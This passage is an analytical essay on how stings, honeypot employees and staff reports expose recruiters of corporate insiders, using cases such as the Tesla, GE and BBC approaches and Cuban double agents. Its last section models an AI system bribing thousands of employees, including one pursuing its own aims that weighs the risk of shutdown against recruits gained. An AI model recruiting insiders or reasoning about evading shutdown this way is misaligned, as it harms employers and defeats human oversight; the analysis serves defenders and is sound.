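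While a sting runs, a recruiter who believes that an insider is about to agree has a reason to wait. Kriuchkov changed his travel plans more than once to meet the employee again. American officials kept Xu's arrest quiet for six months, until what ClearanceJobs (2018) called "other parts of the operation" were complete. Ji was arrested about two weeks before they announced it. The secrecy may have hidden Xu's arrest from his sources better than from his employer, because somebody remotely wiped his travelling companion's phone shortly after Xu was arrested.

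### How one report can reach other recruits

Stings change the earlier calculations in two ways.

Stings mean that a recruiter can't rely on everyone who appears to agree. Suppose that 1% of the people approached accept and 5% report the approach, that defenders recognise half of the reports, and that investigators turn one in five recognised reports into a sting. Stings then make up 0.5% of approaches, compared with 1% that end in real acceptance, so one in three of the people who seem to agree is working with investigators. If a recruiter needs three insiders and takes the first three who say yes, the chance that all of them are genuine is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

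Stings can also make a recruiter lose more in a larger campaign, as the fourth premise requires, because a recruiter who has dealt with more people usually has more names in the records that investigators seize.

Let p be the chance that one approach leads to a successful sting, and f the share of the recruiter's real recruits that such a sting exposes. If further stings expose nobody new, the expected number of recruits kept is roughly

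n × a × (1 − f × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ))

Suppose one sting in five succeeds, so that p is 0.1% in the example above, and f is 80%. A recruiter who makes 1,000 approaches gains ten recruits on average and keeps about five. One who makes 5,000 gains 50 and keeps about ten. The share that survives falls from a half to a fifth, but the larger campaign still leaves the recruiter with more people. Asking more people becomes self-defeating only if stings expose nearly all the recruits, or if the arrest comes early enough to stop most of the approaches.

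The 80% is invented, and the three cases provide no better figure. Hull would not say how many investigations grew out of Xu's records. Nothing in the court papers shows that Kriuchkov's arrest exposed any other insider, although he talked about others. The cases can't be used to estimate p either, because prosecutors publicise the stings that work and have nothing to announce when a recruiter stops replying.

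### When the recruiter stays out of reach

All three men ended up where police could arrest them. Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada and Hansen lived in Utah, but investigators had to lure Xu out of a safe country to Brussels. Hull said in June 2026 that, to his knowledge, Xu's was still the only extradition of a Chinese intelligence officer to the United States. The formula above therefore overstates defenders' chances when the recruiter stays abroad, because no sting can then lead to an arrest while he remains out of reach.

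Intermediaries limit what investigators learn. Kriuchkov admitted that he did not understand the technical side of the plan very well, and he had to ask the group about money. Arresting him removed the member who had travelled but left the people who gave the orders in place. A sting can sometimes reach the person behind an intermediary, however. Xu first contacted the engineer through the university official, so the FBI had the engineer offer to visit at Chinese New Year, when the university would be empty. The official then passed him on to Xu.

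Investigators can still learn something from a recruiter whom they cannot arrest:

- **Accounts.** The FBI identified Xu from his online accounts while he was still in China. This depended on his using American services that had to obey an American warrant, and The New York Times called the link between his email addresses and his phones a lucky break.
- **Payments.** The FBI arranged to set up the Tesla employee's Bitcoin wallet itself, so that it would have access to the wallet when the advance arrived. The group promised about $10,000 but postponed the payment. In Hansen's case, prosecutors said that he had brought home more money than investigators could trace, according to KSL's *Retired Utah Army officer turned spy for China headed to prison*.
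- **Instructions.** Xu asked for design details of the casing around GE's fan blades, which told the company what it most needed to protect. Kriuchkov's group planned to write malware specifically for Tesla's network. If the sting had lasted until the group delivered it, investigators would have had a copy.

None of the three cases involved a software recruiter, so applying them to one is guesswork. Police could not arrest the software, though they might arrest whoever operated it. A sting could also help them find the accounts it used, the computers it ran on and the source of its money, and shutting those down might be the nearest equivalent to an arrest. If the software kept records of all its conversations in one place, seizing them could expose even more recruits than Xu's phones did. But an employee who only pretended to accept would do little to slow the software down. Kriuchkov spent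 weeks on one employee, whereas software could carry on thousands of other conversations at the same time.

### The cost of running many stings

The Xu investigation involved an unusually large number of people. Hull said that at one point most of the FBI's Mandarin linguists were working on it, because the recovered data exceeded five terabytes. On the day of the arrest, dozens of Belgian police officers took part, and every FBI employee at the Brussels embassy posed as the engineer's colleagues at brunch. Six agencies investigated Hansen. The Tesla operation was smaller, but it needed agents to watch the meetings and a translator for the recordings.

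Such effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high. GE estimated that losing the contents of the engineer's work laptop would have cost it $1.42 billion. The trial court used a much more cautious method for sentencing and put the intended loss at about $50 million. Few employers could expect the same help if a stranger messaged one of their support workers.

Investigators could not run an operation like this for every report of a broad campaign. A thousand approaches with a 5% reporting rate produce 50 reports on average, and recognising half of them leaves 25 possible stings. If all 25 concern one recruiter, investigators may need only one or two, and can choose the most willing and convincing employees. But they first have to link the reports. Otherwise, different offices may run separate stings against the same recruiter, or choose an employee the recruiter has already lost interest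 in.

The employer also has to agree to hold off on firing the employee. Hull said that many companies, when the FBI tells them about a worrying employee, fire the person and say thank you, "and that's the end of it". That may be reasonable for a company that wants the problem gone, but it rules out the kind of sting the FBI used to reach Xu.

Delaying a warning to staff so that a sting can continue is riskier when the recruiter is approaching many people. An immediate warning could prevent further acceptances, but it could also alert the recruiter and ruin the sting. At Tesla, the only employee investigators knew Kriuchkov was trying to recruit was already working with them, so two more weeks of meetings carried little risk. If a recruiter has written to 1,000 employees and 1% are inclined to accept, ten people may be making up their minds during a two-week sting. A company in that position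 may do better to warn everyone at once, even if the recruiter then disappears.

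## Honeypot insiders who only pretend to accept

A honeypot insider is a real or invented employee who works for the defender and pretends to be open to recruitment. A honeypot is in place before anyone makes an approach, so the Tesla employee, who began working with the FBI only after reporting one, does not count. This makes honeypots useful in workplaces where ordinary staff never report anything, which is where the detection-risk argument is weakest.

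Researchers have built something similar for an earlier stage of an attack, when outsiders study a company's staff online to choose a target. *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles* (2018) points out that this scouting is extremely hard to detect because it happens outside the company's premises. One remedy is to plant artificial profiles. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020) surveys work in which Paradise and colleagues added invented people to an organisation's networks on the professional networking sites LinkedIn and Xing, then analysed the profiles that sent them friend requests. Unlike these invented people, who only had to exist, a honeypot insider also has to hold a conversation and agree to take part.

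### How a few honeypots spoil many acceptances

Let h be the share of acceptances that come from honeypots. As with stings, if each acceptance is independently false with chance h, the chance that k of them are all real is

(1 − h)ᵏ

With h at 10% and k at 10, the chance that none of the recruits is a honeypot is about 35%, so the recruiter would probably have at least one honeypot in the group.

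It might seem that a company would need a great many honeypots to reach 10%. It needs very few, because h is a share of the people who accept and not of the whole staff, and real acceptance is rare. Take a company with 1,000 employees, of whom ten would truly accept and five are honeypots. A recruiter who asks everyone gets 15 acceptances, and a third of them are false, although honeypots make up only 0.5% of the staff. If the recruiter picks three of the 15 at random, the chance that all three are real is 10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13, or about 26%. (The formula above gives 30%. It is slightly too high here because each real recruit whom the recruiter picks leaves fewer real ones among the rest.)

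| Honeypots among 1,000 staff | Share of acceptances that are false | Chance that three picked at random are all real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 73% |
| 2 | 17% | 55% |
| 3 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% |

The first few honeypots make the most difference, but they would matter little if acceptance were common. With 100 employees willing to accept instead of ten, five honeypots would make up less than 5% of acceptances, and the recruiter would have an 86% chance of picking three real recruits.

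One honeypot among three recruits ruins the plan if all three have to act together. If they work separately and know nothing of each other, the honeypot sees only its own dealings with the recruiter, and the other two can carry on until investigators trace them some other way.

Honeypots also raise the chance of a report, which grows with each approach. Suppose nobody else at the company reports an approach. A recruiter who asks five employees at random has a 2.5% chance of reaching at least one of the five honeypots. The chance is 23% for 50 approaches and 97% for 500. If the recruiter asks people one at a time, they will find an average of 10/6, or about 1.7, real recruits before the first honeypot. Without honeypots, nothing at this company would stop the recruiter from finding all ten.

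A honeypot's report also avoids the problem of going unrecognised, since it goes to the people who set the honeypot up. In the earlier example, the exposure rate, q, was 1% and one recognised report destroyed all the recruiter's gains. Making 0.5% of the staff honeypots raises q to about 1.5% and cuts the recruiter's best number of approaches from about 100 to about 67.

### An invented employee and a BBC reporter

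In August 2021 the email security company Abnormal Security blocked messages that offered its customers' employees $1 million in bitcoin, or 40% of a supposed $2.5 million ransom, for installing ransomware at work. Its researchers then posed as an invented employee and wrote to the sender to ask what they needed to do. The sender replied half an hour later, asking whether the employee could get into their company's server.

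During the five-day conversation described in *Nigerian Ransomware* (Hassold, 2021), the researchers got a copy of the ransomware and learned that the sender had collected his targets from LinkedIn and had turned to bribery after failing to phish senior executives. He claimed to have programmed the ransomware himself, but all the code was freely available online. He soon mentioned a ransom of $250,000, then lowered it to $120,000 when he heard that the invented company had an annual revenue of $50 million. When the researchers said they were worried about being cheated, he sent a link to his own LinkedIn profile, which gave his full name. He later deleted those messages, but the researchers had expected that and saved screenshots.

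Nigerian police arrested a 23-year-old suspect later that year, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site. This campaign therefore reached the fourth level of exposure, as few broad campaigns in the public record have. No employee who refused had to identify him. The researchers had seen the emails because their company filters its customers' mail, and he gave them the rest of the information himself.

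By the strict definition, the invented employee was not a honeypot, because Abnormal Security created it after the mailing. The timing seems to have made no difference to the recruiter, who apparently did not notice that he had never written to anyone at the employee's supposed company.

An investigator told KrebsOnSecurity that the suspect said nobody had accepted his offer for almost a week after he began sending it. If so, the invented employee may have been the only one accepting for part of that time, which would have put h close to 100%. After news outlets published his name, he received thousands of inquiries from people interested in the idea, though some were presumably journalists, researchers or jokers. Publicity that exposes a recruiter can also advertise the offer, which is a reason for defenders to go to the police before the press.

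In July 2025 a stranger calling themselves Syndicate offered Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, and later raised the share to 25%. Tidy recounted in *'You'll never need to work again'* that he took advice from a senior editor and then pretended to be interested. The stranger claimed to work for the ransomware group Medusa and named two hacked organisations, a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider, where insiders had supposedly helped. To prove the offer was serious, the stranger proposed a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

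After three days, Tidy stalled so he could consult the BBC's information security team. The recruiters lost patience, and his phone began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. Approving one by mistake would have let them in. The BBC cut him off from all its systems as a precaution. The recruiters apologised that evening and said the deal still stood, but when he did not answer for a few days, they deleted their account.

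Defenders learned much less from this conversation than Abnormal Security had learned from its own, though the pretence was much the same. They got a claimed affiliation and two leads that might have been boasts, but no names, whereas the recruiter Abnormal Security spoke to revealed his identity.

Tidy's experience also suggests a risk in using a real employee as a honeypot instead of an invented one. A recruiter who talks to a real employee for days may attack that person's account instead of waiting for an answer. A company that asks an employee to act as a honeypot should first remove that person's access to anything important. The BBC removed Tidy's access only after the login requests had started.

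### The CIA's agents in Cuba

In the largest known case, Cuba's intelligence service was defending against recruitment by the CIA. On 6 June 1987, Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, a Cuban intelligence major based in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. Anderson and Van Atta's newspaper column *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* reported that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been loyal to Fidel Castro.

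No published source gives the total number of agents, so the "nearly every" claim can't be checked. Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007, put the number of false agents at four dozen, according to MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012). Those 48 would be 96% of the CIA's agents in Cuba over those years if it had 50, but 53% if it had 90.

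Other evidence supports a count in the dozens. Cuban television showed 27 of the double agents in 1987, along with radios and other equipment from the CIA, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, which reports on a journal article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian. The Cuban government had reason to exaggerate, but Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, also said that double agents in Cuba had duped the agency.

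The share of the CIA's Cuban agents who were false is less certain. The columnists Anderson and Van Atta cited unnamed CIA sources who believed Aspillaga because he had supplied enough names and dates. A former American counterintelligence official told The Miami Herald in 1987 that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major intelligence officer and might be misleading the CIA. Latell's book, *Castro's Secrets*, also has critics. In a review with the same title, Amuchastegui wanted an "antidote book" to go with it. It seems safe to say that dozens of the agents were false, and likely that most were, but the claim that nearly all were depends much more heavily on one defector's word.

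The deception lasted a little over two decades. The 40-year period mentioned in the Washington Free Beacon's report cannot be right, because Castro had been in power for less than 29 years when Aspillaga defected. Counting from the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 gives 26 years at most, and the double agents claimed up to 20.

Not all of the Cuban double agents were honeypots in the sense used here. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reports on ten who would qualify, because they said at a press conference in July 1987 that they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they ever met the CIA. But *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review in the CIA's own journal, describes Latell's four dozen as spies whom Cuba had "discovered and flipped", and mentions planted agents as an addition. MercoPress describes the same four dozen as Cuban recruits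 from the start. An agent whom Cuba caught and turned had first accepted the CIA's offer sincerely, so such a case is evidence of good detective work rather than of honeypots. The sources do not show how many of the agents were turned and how many were planted.

Cuban officers sometimes prepared a honeypot at short notice. One defector recalled that when they learned which person a CIA officer was interested in, they would get to that person first. In East Germany, spymaster Markus Wolf's service identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans and sent him double agents. Wolf wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in East Germany had either been turned or worked for his side from the start.

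These were police states with large security services and, in Cuba's case, many enthusiastic young supporters to choose from. No company has anything comparable. But a company with a thousand staff may need only five honeypots, because so few of its other employees would accept.

### Doubt as a deterrent

A recruiter who suspects that some acceptances are false has to check all of them, including the genuine ones. In the example with ten real acceptances and five honeypots, if each check takes 20 hours, checking all 15 people takes 300 hours, or 30 hours for each real recruit. A campaign ten times as large brings in 150 acceptances and needs 3,000 hours of checking. Sending the extra messages may take almost no effort, but the checking time grows in proportion to the number of acceptances, which removes much of the advantage of soliciting many insiders.

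Checks also make mistakes. Say that they catch 70% of honeypots but turn away 30% of real recruits, some of whom take offence or lose their nerve. That leaves seven of the ten real recruits and an average of 1.5 of the five honeypots, so about 18% of those who pass are still honeypots. The chance that three of them are all real rises from 26% to roughly 56%, but the checks take 300 hours and lose the recruiter three willing people.

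The sociologist Diego Gambetta has studied how criminals deal with this kind of doubt among themselves. His book *Codes of the underworld* begins with the problem that people planning crimes can't freely advertise and have no formal institutions to vouch for anyone. They also can't rely much on reputation, because information about it travels with difficulty in the underworld and is often unreliable, according to the RCMP's *A matter of mistrust*, an article in a Canadian police magazine. So they look for signals that would harm an impostor too much to be worth faking. Reason's review of the book, *Reading People's Faces*, gives the example of a facial tattoo. Its wearer evidently expects to spend life in prison or among people who respect prison experience, so an undercover officer who hopes to go home after the job would probably hesitate to get one. In an interview excerpted by The Society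 Pages, Gambetta said that such signals often look irrational to outsiders, and that they include revealing one's own past misdeeds.

This reasoning suggests that insiders are harder to recruit than career criminals. An office worker who has never broken the law has no past crimes to reveal and shares no criminal contacts with the recruiter, so a sincere first-time recruit looks much like a honeypot. A test demanding enough to expose an impostor will also scare off many employees who might have done a single discreet favour.

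A company can't let its honeypot do real damage to win a recruiter's trust, so it has to decide in advance what the honeypot may hand over. GE did this when it approved the made-up files that its engineer sent to Xu Yanjun. Some recruiters will ask for more and break off contact when they don't get it. The company then loses a source of information, but the recruiter has spent time and still has no recruit.

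Honeypots could also deter recruiters from approaching many other insiders. The first rule of James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, is to take the offensive, through double agents and penetration of rival services (summarised in The Washington Times, 2019). This keeps rivals who know about it off balance. A company could say publicly that it has honeypots without saying how many. It could even say so without having any, since a recruiter can't easily disprove the claim.

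Doubt can also make real acceptances rarer, because an employee who has heard of honeypots and fake offers may wonder whether an offer is a trap. Tidy told his recruiter he had this worry, and the recruiter had to respond with links and a promised deposit. If such doubt cut the number of willing employees in the example from ten to five, honeypots would account for half of all acceptances, and the chance of picking three real recruits would drop from 26% to 8%.

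So far, however, there is little sign that broad recruiters worry about honeypots. The man who wrote to Abnormal Security's customers gave his name to somebody he had known for less than a week. The people who contacted Tidy wrongly assumed that he had high-level access to BBC systems, and he was never sure they knew he reported on cybercrime. The group they said they belonged to had hacked more than 300 victims, according to American authorities. These are only two cases, and both became public because the recruiters were careless enough to talk to researchers and journalists. Published accounts would not include recruiters who were deterred, or who checked and walked away.

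A recruiter who skips the checks can keep approaching people quickly, but is more likely to confide in a honeypot. Honeypots then fail as a deterrent but become more useful as sources of information.

### Access, cost and distrust

A honeypot needs believable access to something worth stealing, or it will attract nobody. Criminals who write to strangers have been fairly easy to convince. When Abnormal Security's invented employee said he could reach the server, the recruiter believed him. A patient state intelligence service would presumably look for a work history, colleagues and some trace of the person outside one website. *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles* describes software that builds fake profiles from statistical patterns in real ones, and reports that the results are indistinguishable from genuine profiles. But if a recruiter wants to meet in person, the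 honeypot has to be a real employee.

Intelligence officers have long warned about the burdens of running double agents. Latell said it is "difficult to keep one double agent in play", let alone dozens. A CIA article, *Observations on Double Agent*, calls a double agent "a condoned channel of communication with the enemy" and recommends weighing the net advantage carefully, since information can flow out through that channel as well as in. The strain on the double agent can last for decades. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2022) draws on interviews with a man known as M, who worked as a double agent for the Dutch security service and the CIA from the 1960s to the 1990s.

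The Office of Strategic Services, the new American intelligence agency of the Second World War, ran double-agent operations in 1944 and 1945, although Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* says one might expect only experienced services to attempt anything so complex and risky. A company's honeypot also has a much smaller job, since it does not have to feed a foreign government false information for years. An invented insider costs little until somebody writes to it. Most of the expense comes with a live conversation, and by then the company knows it has a recruiter to investigate. Abnormal Security's conversation took five days.

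*Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* treats honeypot profiles as an ethical problem because they deceive a network's other users as well as attackers. Inside a company, employees who know that some colleagues are only pretending to accept approaches may wonder who else is pretending, and may trust the security office less. If they report fewer real approaches as a result, honeypots could do more harm than good.

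The proportional fall in reporting that would cancel out the gain from honeypots depends on how much employees reported in the first place. Suppose that the security office recognises half of all reports and that 0.5% of the staff are honeypots. If employees report 2% of approaches, reporting would have to fall by half, to 1%, to cancel out the gain. If they report 10%, a fall to 9% would be enough. Honeypots therefore offer little benefit to a company whose staff already report well, and they put more reporting at risk there than at a company whose staff report almost nothing.

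A company can reduce the distrust by restricting honeypots to answering recruiters. They should not make offers to colleagues or pass on gossip about them, and the company can tell its staff about these limits without naming the honeypots. The limits distinguish honeypots from the fake offers that a company might use to measure its reporting rate, which target ordinary employees. Invented employees cause less distrust than real ones because nobody has shared an office with them.

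Recruiters can also guess that an acceptance is false, and the best evidence on how well they guess comes from Cuba. The CIA had procedures for vetting agents, but dozens of false ones got past it for more than 20 years. In March 1989 a Cuban lieutenant colonel asked the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, how the CIA vetted agents and how to train double agents to pass, according to Stasi files cited by García Vázquez (2018).

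But the CIA may have been easier to fool than a recruiter with different incentives. Fischer blamed its bureaucratic culture and careerism, and accused it of continuing to handle Soviet agents it knew were frauds. The Washington Free Beacon reports that from the 1970s many CIA officers dismissed questions about loyalty as "sickthink". An officer whose career depends on recruiting many agents has a reason not to look too closely at them. A criminal paid only when the ransomware runs has no such reason, and would probably notice within days or weeks that a recruit never delivers.

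## Whether an AI that approaches thousands at once escapes the argument

Police could arrest Kriuchkov because he had flown to the United States, and Xu because he agreed to meet in Brussels. An AI system would do neither. It also has no career to protect and can carry on after any number of refusals, so some of the risks that kept human recruiters cautious don't apply to it. But someone could still report the offer, because that risk depends on the people who hear it.

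### The case for an AI recruiter

An AI recruiter's main advantage would be the number of tailored conversations it could hold at once. SCSP, a think tank, puts this number in the hundreds in the summary of its report on AI in espionage, but elsewhere writes of dozens, or of "dozens or hundreds", limited only by computing resources. In SCSP's fictional example, set in 2028, the software chats with one foreign researcher for about a week before a human officer takes over.

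Going from hundreds of approaches to thousands looks feasible, since it mainly takes more computers. Approaching thousands of people is also not new. In 2017 the German security service accused China of targeting more than 10,000 people through sites such as LinkedIn, according to Cunliffe's *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (2023). Western services were still warning about the practice in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026). An AI could add a long personal conversation with each of those people, which would otherwise take a very large staff.

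Romance-baiting scams, in which a fake friend or lover talks the victim into a fraudulent investment, provide the best evidence on how such conversations might go. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text two partners every day for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

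The comparison has weaknesses. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, the two partners recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. But the AI ran on models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. The bigger problem for insider recruitment is that the request looked innocent. Someone can grow fond of a correspondent and still go to the police when offered money for a password.

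Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer, accepts that AI already rivals people at persuasion in some narrow settings, but he argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, that better persuasion should make people more suspicious. If a message might be convincing only because a machine tailored it to the reader, the reader has reason to give less weight to anything that does not arrive in person. Mulligan's argument is about what people ought to do, and the volunteers in the experiment still sent most of their messages to the AI. But nobody had told them that a partner might be a machine, and an employer can tell its staff. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to persuade a real software maintainer and failed because people were vigilant, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

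The remaining claims are that an AI can replace its identities cheaply, pay its recruits, ignore the threat of prison and accept that most attempts will fail. The scammers whom Gressel and colleagues studied often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile. SCSP expects one system to run many invented people and to use digital currencies to match each payment to what a source delivers. A human officer who makes an offer to a near-stranger usually takes a large risk for a small chance of success, and a former KGB officer quoted by Cunliffe said that such quick offers often failed. A failed attempt by software wastes some messages and a little computing time, although scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

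These are good reasons to expect more approaches. They are much weaker reasons to expect fewer reports per approach.

### Five thousand offers

Suppose an AI openly offers money to 5,000 insiders. Half a percent accept, 2% report the offer, and the people who receive the reports recognise one in ten as real. The acceptance rate is invented, but the other two figures favour the recruiter, because 2% is the bottom of the range suggested earlier for commercial staff and 10% assumes rather careless recipients.

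On average, the AI gets 25 recruits, but employees also make 100 reports, ten of which the recipients recognise. The exposure rate, q, is 0.2%, so the chance that nobody recognises a report is 0.998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. To keep that chance above one half, q would have to be below about 1 in 7,200, a fourteenth of the assumed rate. If employees still reported 2% of the offers, the recipients would have to dismiss 143 of every 144 genuine reports.

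A campaign of the size that SCSP describes carries a very different risk. With 300 offers at the same rates, the AI gets 1.5 recruits on average, and there is a 55% chance that nobody recognises a report. Making thousands of offers instead of hundreds brings in many more recruits, but it also makes it almost certain that the AI will be discovered.

Greater persuasiveness does not remove this problem. If the AI doubles its acceptance rate to 1%, it gets 50 recruits from the 5,000 offers, but the expected number of recognised reports is still ten. To lower that number, it would have to make people less willing to report, which is a different skill. Friendly conversation might do that, since people may hesitate to denounce someone they like, but it might also make them more willing to report if they find out they have been talking to an AI. SCSP warns that a source who learns that the trusted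 contact was a machine may well stop cooperating. Such a person would also have a long conversation to show investigators.

The figure of 1 in 22,000 should not be taken literally, because it assumes that each report has an independent chance of being recognised. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the people handling the reports treat every message of this kind as spam, the chance that nobody recognises one is at least 10%. The assumption can also overstate the chance of escaping notice, because a security officer who might dismiss one strange report will probably not dismiss the fortieth, so the recognition rate should rise as reports accumulate in one office. Discovery remains very likely, but a precise probability would be unjustified.

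### Links between the messages

Ten recognised reports alone do not expose the whole campaign. If the AI uses 100 false identities for 50 conversations each, the ten reports will usually involve nine or ten of them. Blocking those identities reaches about 480 of the 5,000 conversations and perhaps two of the 25 recruits. To reach the rest, defenders have to link the identities to each other.

Approaches from a single source may be easier to link, because they can share traits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to draft invitations to paid consultations. The drafts were addressed to American state officials and policy analysts and purported to come from a Hong Kong company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. But the users wrote their instructions in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the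 mainland and were mostly active during mainland office hours. They also asked for the same elements in each draft, such as flattery about the recipient's government experience and a quick move to a video call.

OpenAI banned the accounts. It saw no evidence that anyone had replied and could not determine whether the users had sent the emails. People ran these accounts and used the AI for drafting, so working hours would be less useful for detecting fully automated software, though the repeated structure could still be a good clue.

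No recipient needed to report anything in this case. A company that supplies an AI model can see requests from many accounts, including requests for messages that nobody ever sends. The exposure rate leaves out this route to detection, so it understates the risk for a recruiter that depends on a commercial model. The route disappears if the AI runs on computers its operators control.

Looking for suspicious wording is much less effective than looking at a whole account. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters for harmful text on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters detected none of them. The conversations were entirely friendly until the request for money. A filter on a company's email would have the same trouble with the early stages of a disguised approach.

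Stored conversations can expose recruits who never reported anything. Cunliffe describes a Chinese case in which a foreign operative known as Feige recruited a man called Li through a messaging service. Once investigators had narrowed their search, Feige's old messages led them to about forty more suspected spies. The account comes from Chinese state media, which had an incentive to make the security services look effective, and few employers could read an outsider's messages as those services did. Still, any recruiter faces this kind of danger. SCSP considers the worst outcome for an AI case officer to be an enemy breaking in and seeing whom it is talking to. A service that divides its sources among fifty officers would be less likely to lose the whole list at once.

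Payments are another link. SCSP warns human spies that every card payment and website visit leaves "digital dust", which an opponent may connect to them years later. An AI has no face for a camera to recognise and no home address, so it avoids part of this problem. But all 25 of its recruits have to receive money, and most will eventually want to spend it. A payment to someone who is only pretending to accept also gives investigators a transaction to trace.

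### When defenders use AI as well

Defenders can use AI to find genuine reports among false alarms. Mulligan expects AI to help security services find the few signs of espionage in large amounts of innocent data, which used to take far too much labour. He is discussing cameras, phones and movements rather than staff reports, but reports should be easier to handle because a person has already noticed something odd and described it.

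Suppose the 100 genuine reports arrive among 1,100 false alarms, about the same proportion as at the American defence agency discussed earlier. If software flags 90% of the genuine reports and 10% of the false alarms, the staff have 200 reports to read instead of 1,200, and almost half of those 200 are genuine. These rates are invented, but much worse software would still be useful.

Any sorting method has limits, which Mulligan illustrates with litter. Many people drop paper cups in the street every day, and occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a message. No system can identify the spy from the act alone, but a security service can examine every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. A fake consultancy offer poses much the same problem, since its text may match a real one word for word. But once one employee's report exposes a false consultancy, the company can search its mail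 for everything else that consultancy has sent.

Defenders can also reply to an approach in the target's name. Cunliffe mentions a Russian operative who pressured an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and American security officials answered as the diplomat and arranged a meeting of their own. Investigators can run only a few such stings by hand, but software could keep up the pretence in every conversation that an employee reports and agrees to hand over. SCSP tells American agencies to expect this from their opponents, and proposes that a human counterintelligence officer oversee each AI operation.

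If defenders turned all ten recognised reports into pretended acceptances, 25 of the AI's 35 apparent recruits would be real. The chance that three picked at random were all real would be about 35%. If better sorting raised the recognition rate from 10% to 50%, there would be 50 pretended acceptances, and that chance would fall to about 3%. As with honeypots, pretended acceptances would do less harm to a recruiter that used its recruits separately.

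Being able to hold many conversations with little effort helps both the AI and the defenders. But it helps the defenders only after an employee reports an approach, because until then they have no conversations to take over.

### What a shutdown would cost

Exposure could be a serious setback for an AI even though nobody can imprison it. Shutting it down, or cutting it off from its accounts and computers, would end all of its conversations at once, whereas Kriuchkov spent less than a year in prison and then went home.

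How serious that is depends on whose purposes the AI serves. If a state or a criminal gang runs it as a tool, its operators can start it again elsewhere with new accounts. They lose some contacts and money, but probably less than if police arrested an experienced officer. If the AI pursues aims of its own, as in Karnofsky's scenario, a permanent shutdown ends its chance of achieving them. People who discovered that one AI had been bribing employees might also restrict others like it.

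Under the earlier formulas, 5,000 offers at the rates above yield 25 recruits if exposure cancels nothing. If a single recognised report destroys everything, the same campaign leaves the AI with an average of 0.001 recruits. It would then do best to make only about 500 offers, which would still leave it with an average of 0.9 recruits and a 63% chance of losing everything. An AI in that position would therefore gain nothing from being able to approach thousands.

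Defenders have seldom stopped the recruiters in the public record, so a recognised report will not usually lead to a shutdown. If only one recognised report in twenty does, the chance of a shutdown during the 5,000 offers is 39%, and the AI keeps 15 recruits on average. A gang might take that risk with a piece of software. An AI that stood to lose all its future influence would have to value 25 insiders very highly to take it, particularly if it could gain influence more safely by waiting.

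Whether an AI's campaign can survive the failure of most of its attempts therefore depends on how they fail. In the example, 4,975 of the 5,000 attempts fail. The 4,875 that go unreported do the campaign almost no harm, but the 100 that lead to reports can endanger all of it.

Cunliffe describes a related difficulty for human officers, which he calls the tradecraft paradox. The more dangerous it is to contact someone, the more an officer needs to know first that the person can be trusted. But in a dangerous place, the officer has few safe ways to find out. He is writing about British and American attempts to recruit senior officials inside Russia and China, where the state can monitor and store online messages. He concludes that the internet, despite its advantages, is unlikely to solve the problem there.

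Most workplaces are far less hostile to a recruiter than Moscow. An ordinary employer cannot read its employees' private messages, so it relies on them to report an approach. The paradox should be weaker there, and a defence laboratory would fall somewhere in between. An AI whose operators don't mind exposure can ignore the paradox, because they don't need to trust anyone before making an offer, but an AI trying to avoid a shutdown has the same problem as the officer.

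### How many of the 25 remain useful

If a recruiter can survive exposure, its success depends on how many recruits it can still use once the defenders respond. Suppose each of the 25 acceptances and ten recognised reports takes five days on average, with delays distributed as in the earlier calculation. The first recognised report then arrives after about half a day. Suppose also that all 5,000 people work for organisations that share warnings, and that a warning stops everyone who has not yet accepted.

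| Warning goes out | Average number who have already accepted |
|---|---|
| At once | 2 |
| After one day | 6 |
| After three days | 12 |
| After a week | 19 |
| After a month | 25 |

A warning within a day prevents about three-quarters of the acceptances. A warning after a month prevents almost none, but some recruits will lose their nerve when they read that their employer knows about the offers, and a review of unusual access may find others. Nobody has published a figure for how many recruits a warning would remove in these ways.

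Whether organisations share warnings matters as much as how quickly they send them. If the 5,000 people worked for 100 organisations, 50 at each, and every organisation warned only its own staff, only nine or ten organisations would recognise any report. Even instant warnings would then fail to protect the other 90 or so, where about 22 of the 25 likely recruits work. A company that tells others about the first report it recognises may protect far more people at other organisations than on its own staff.

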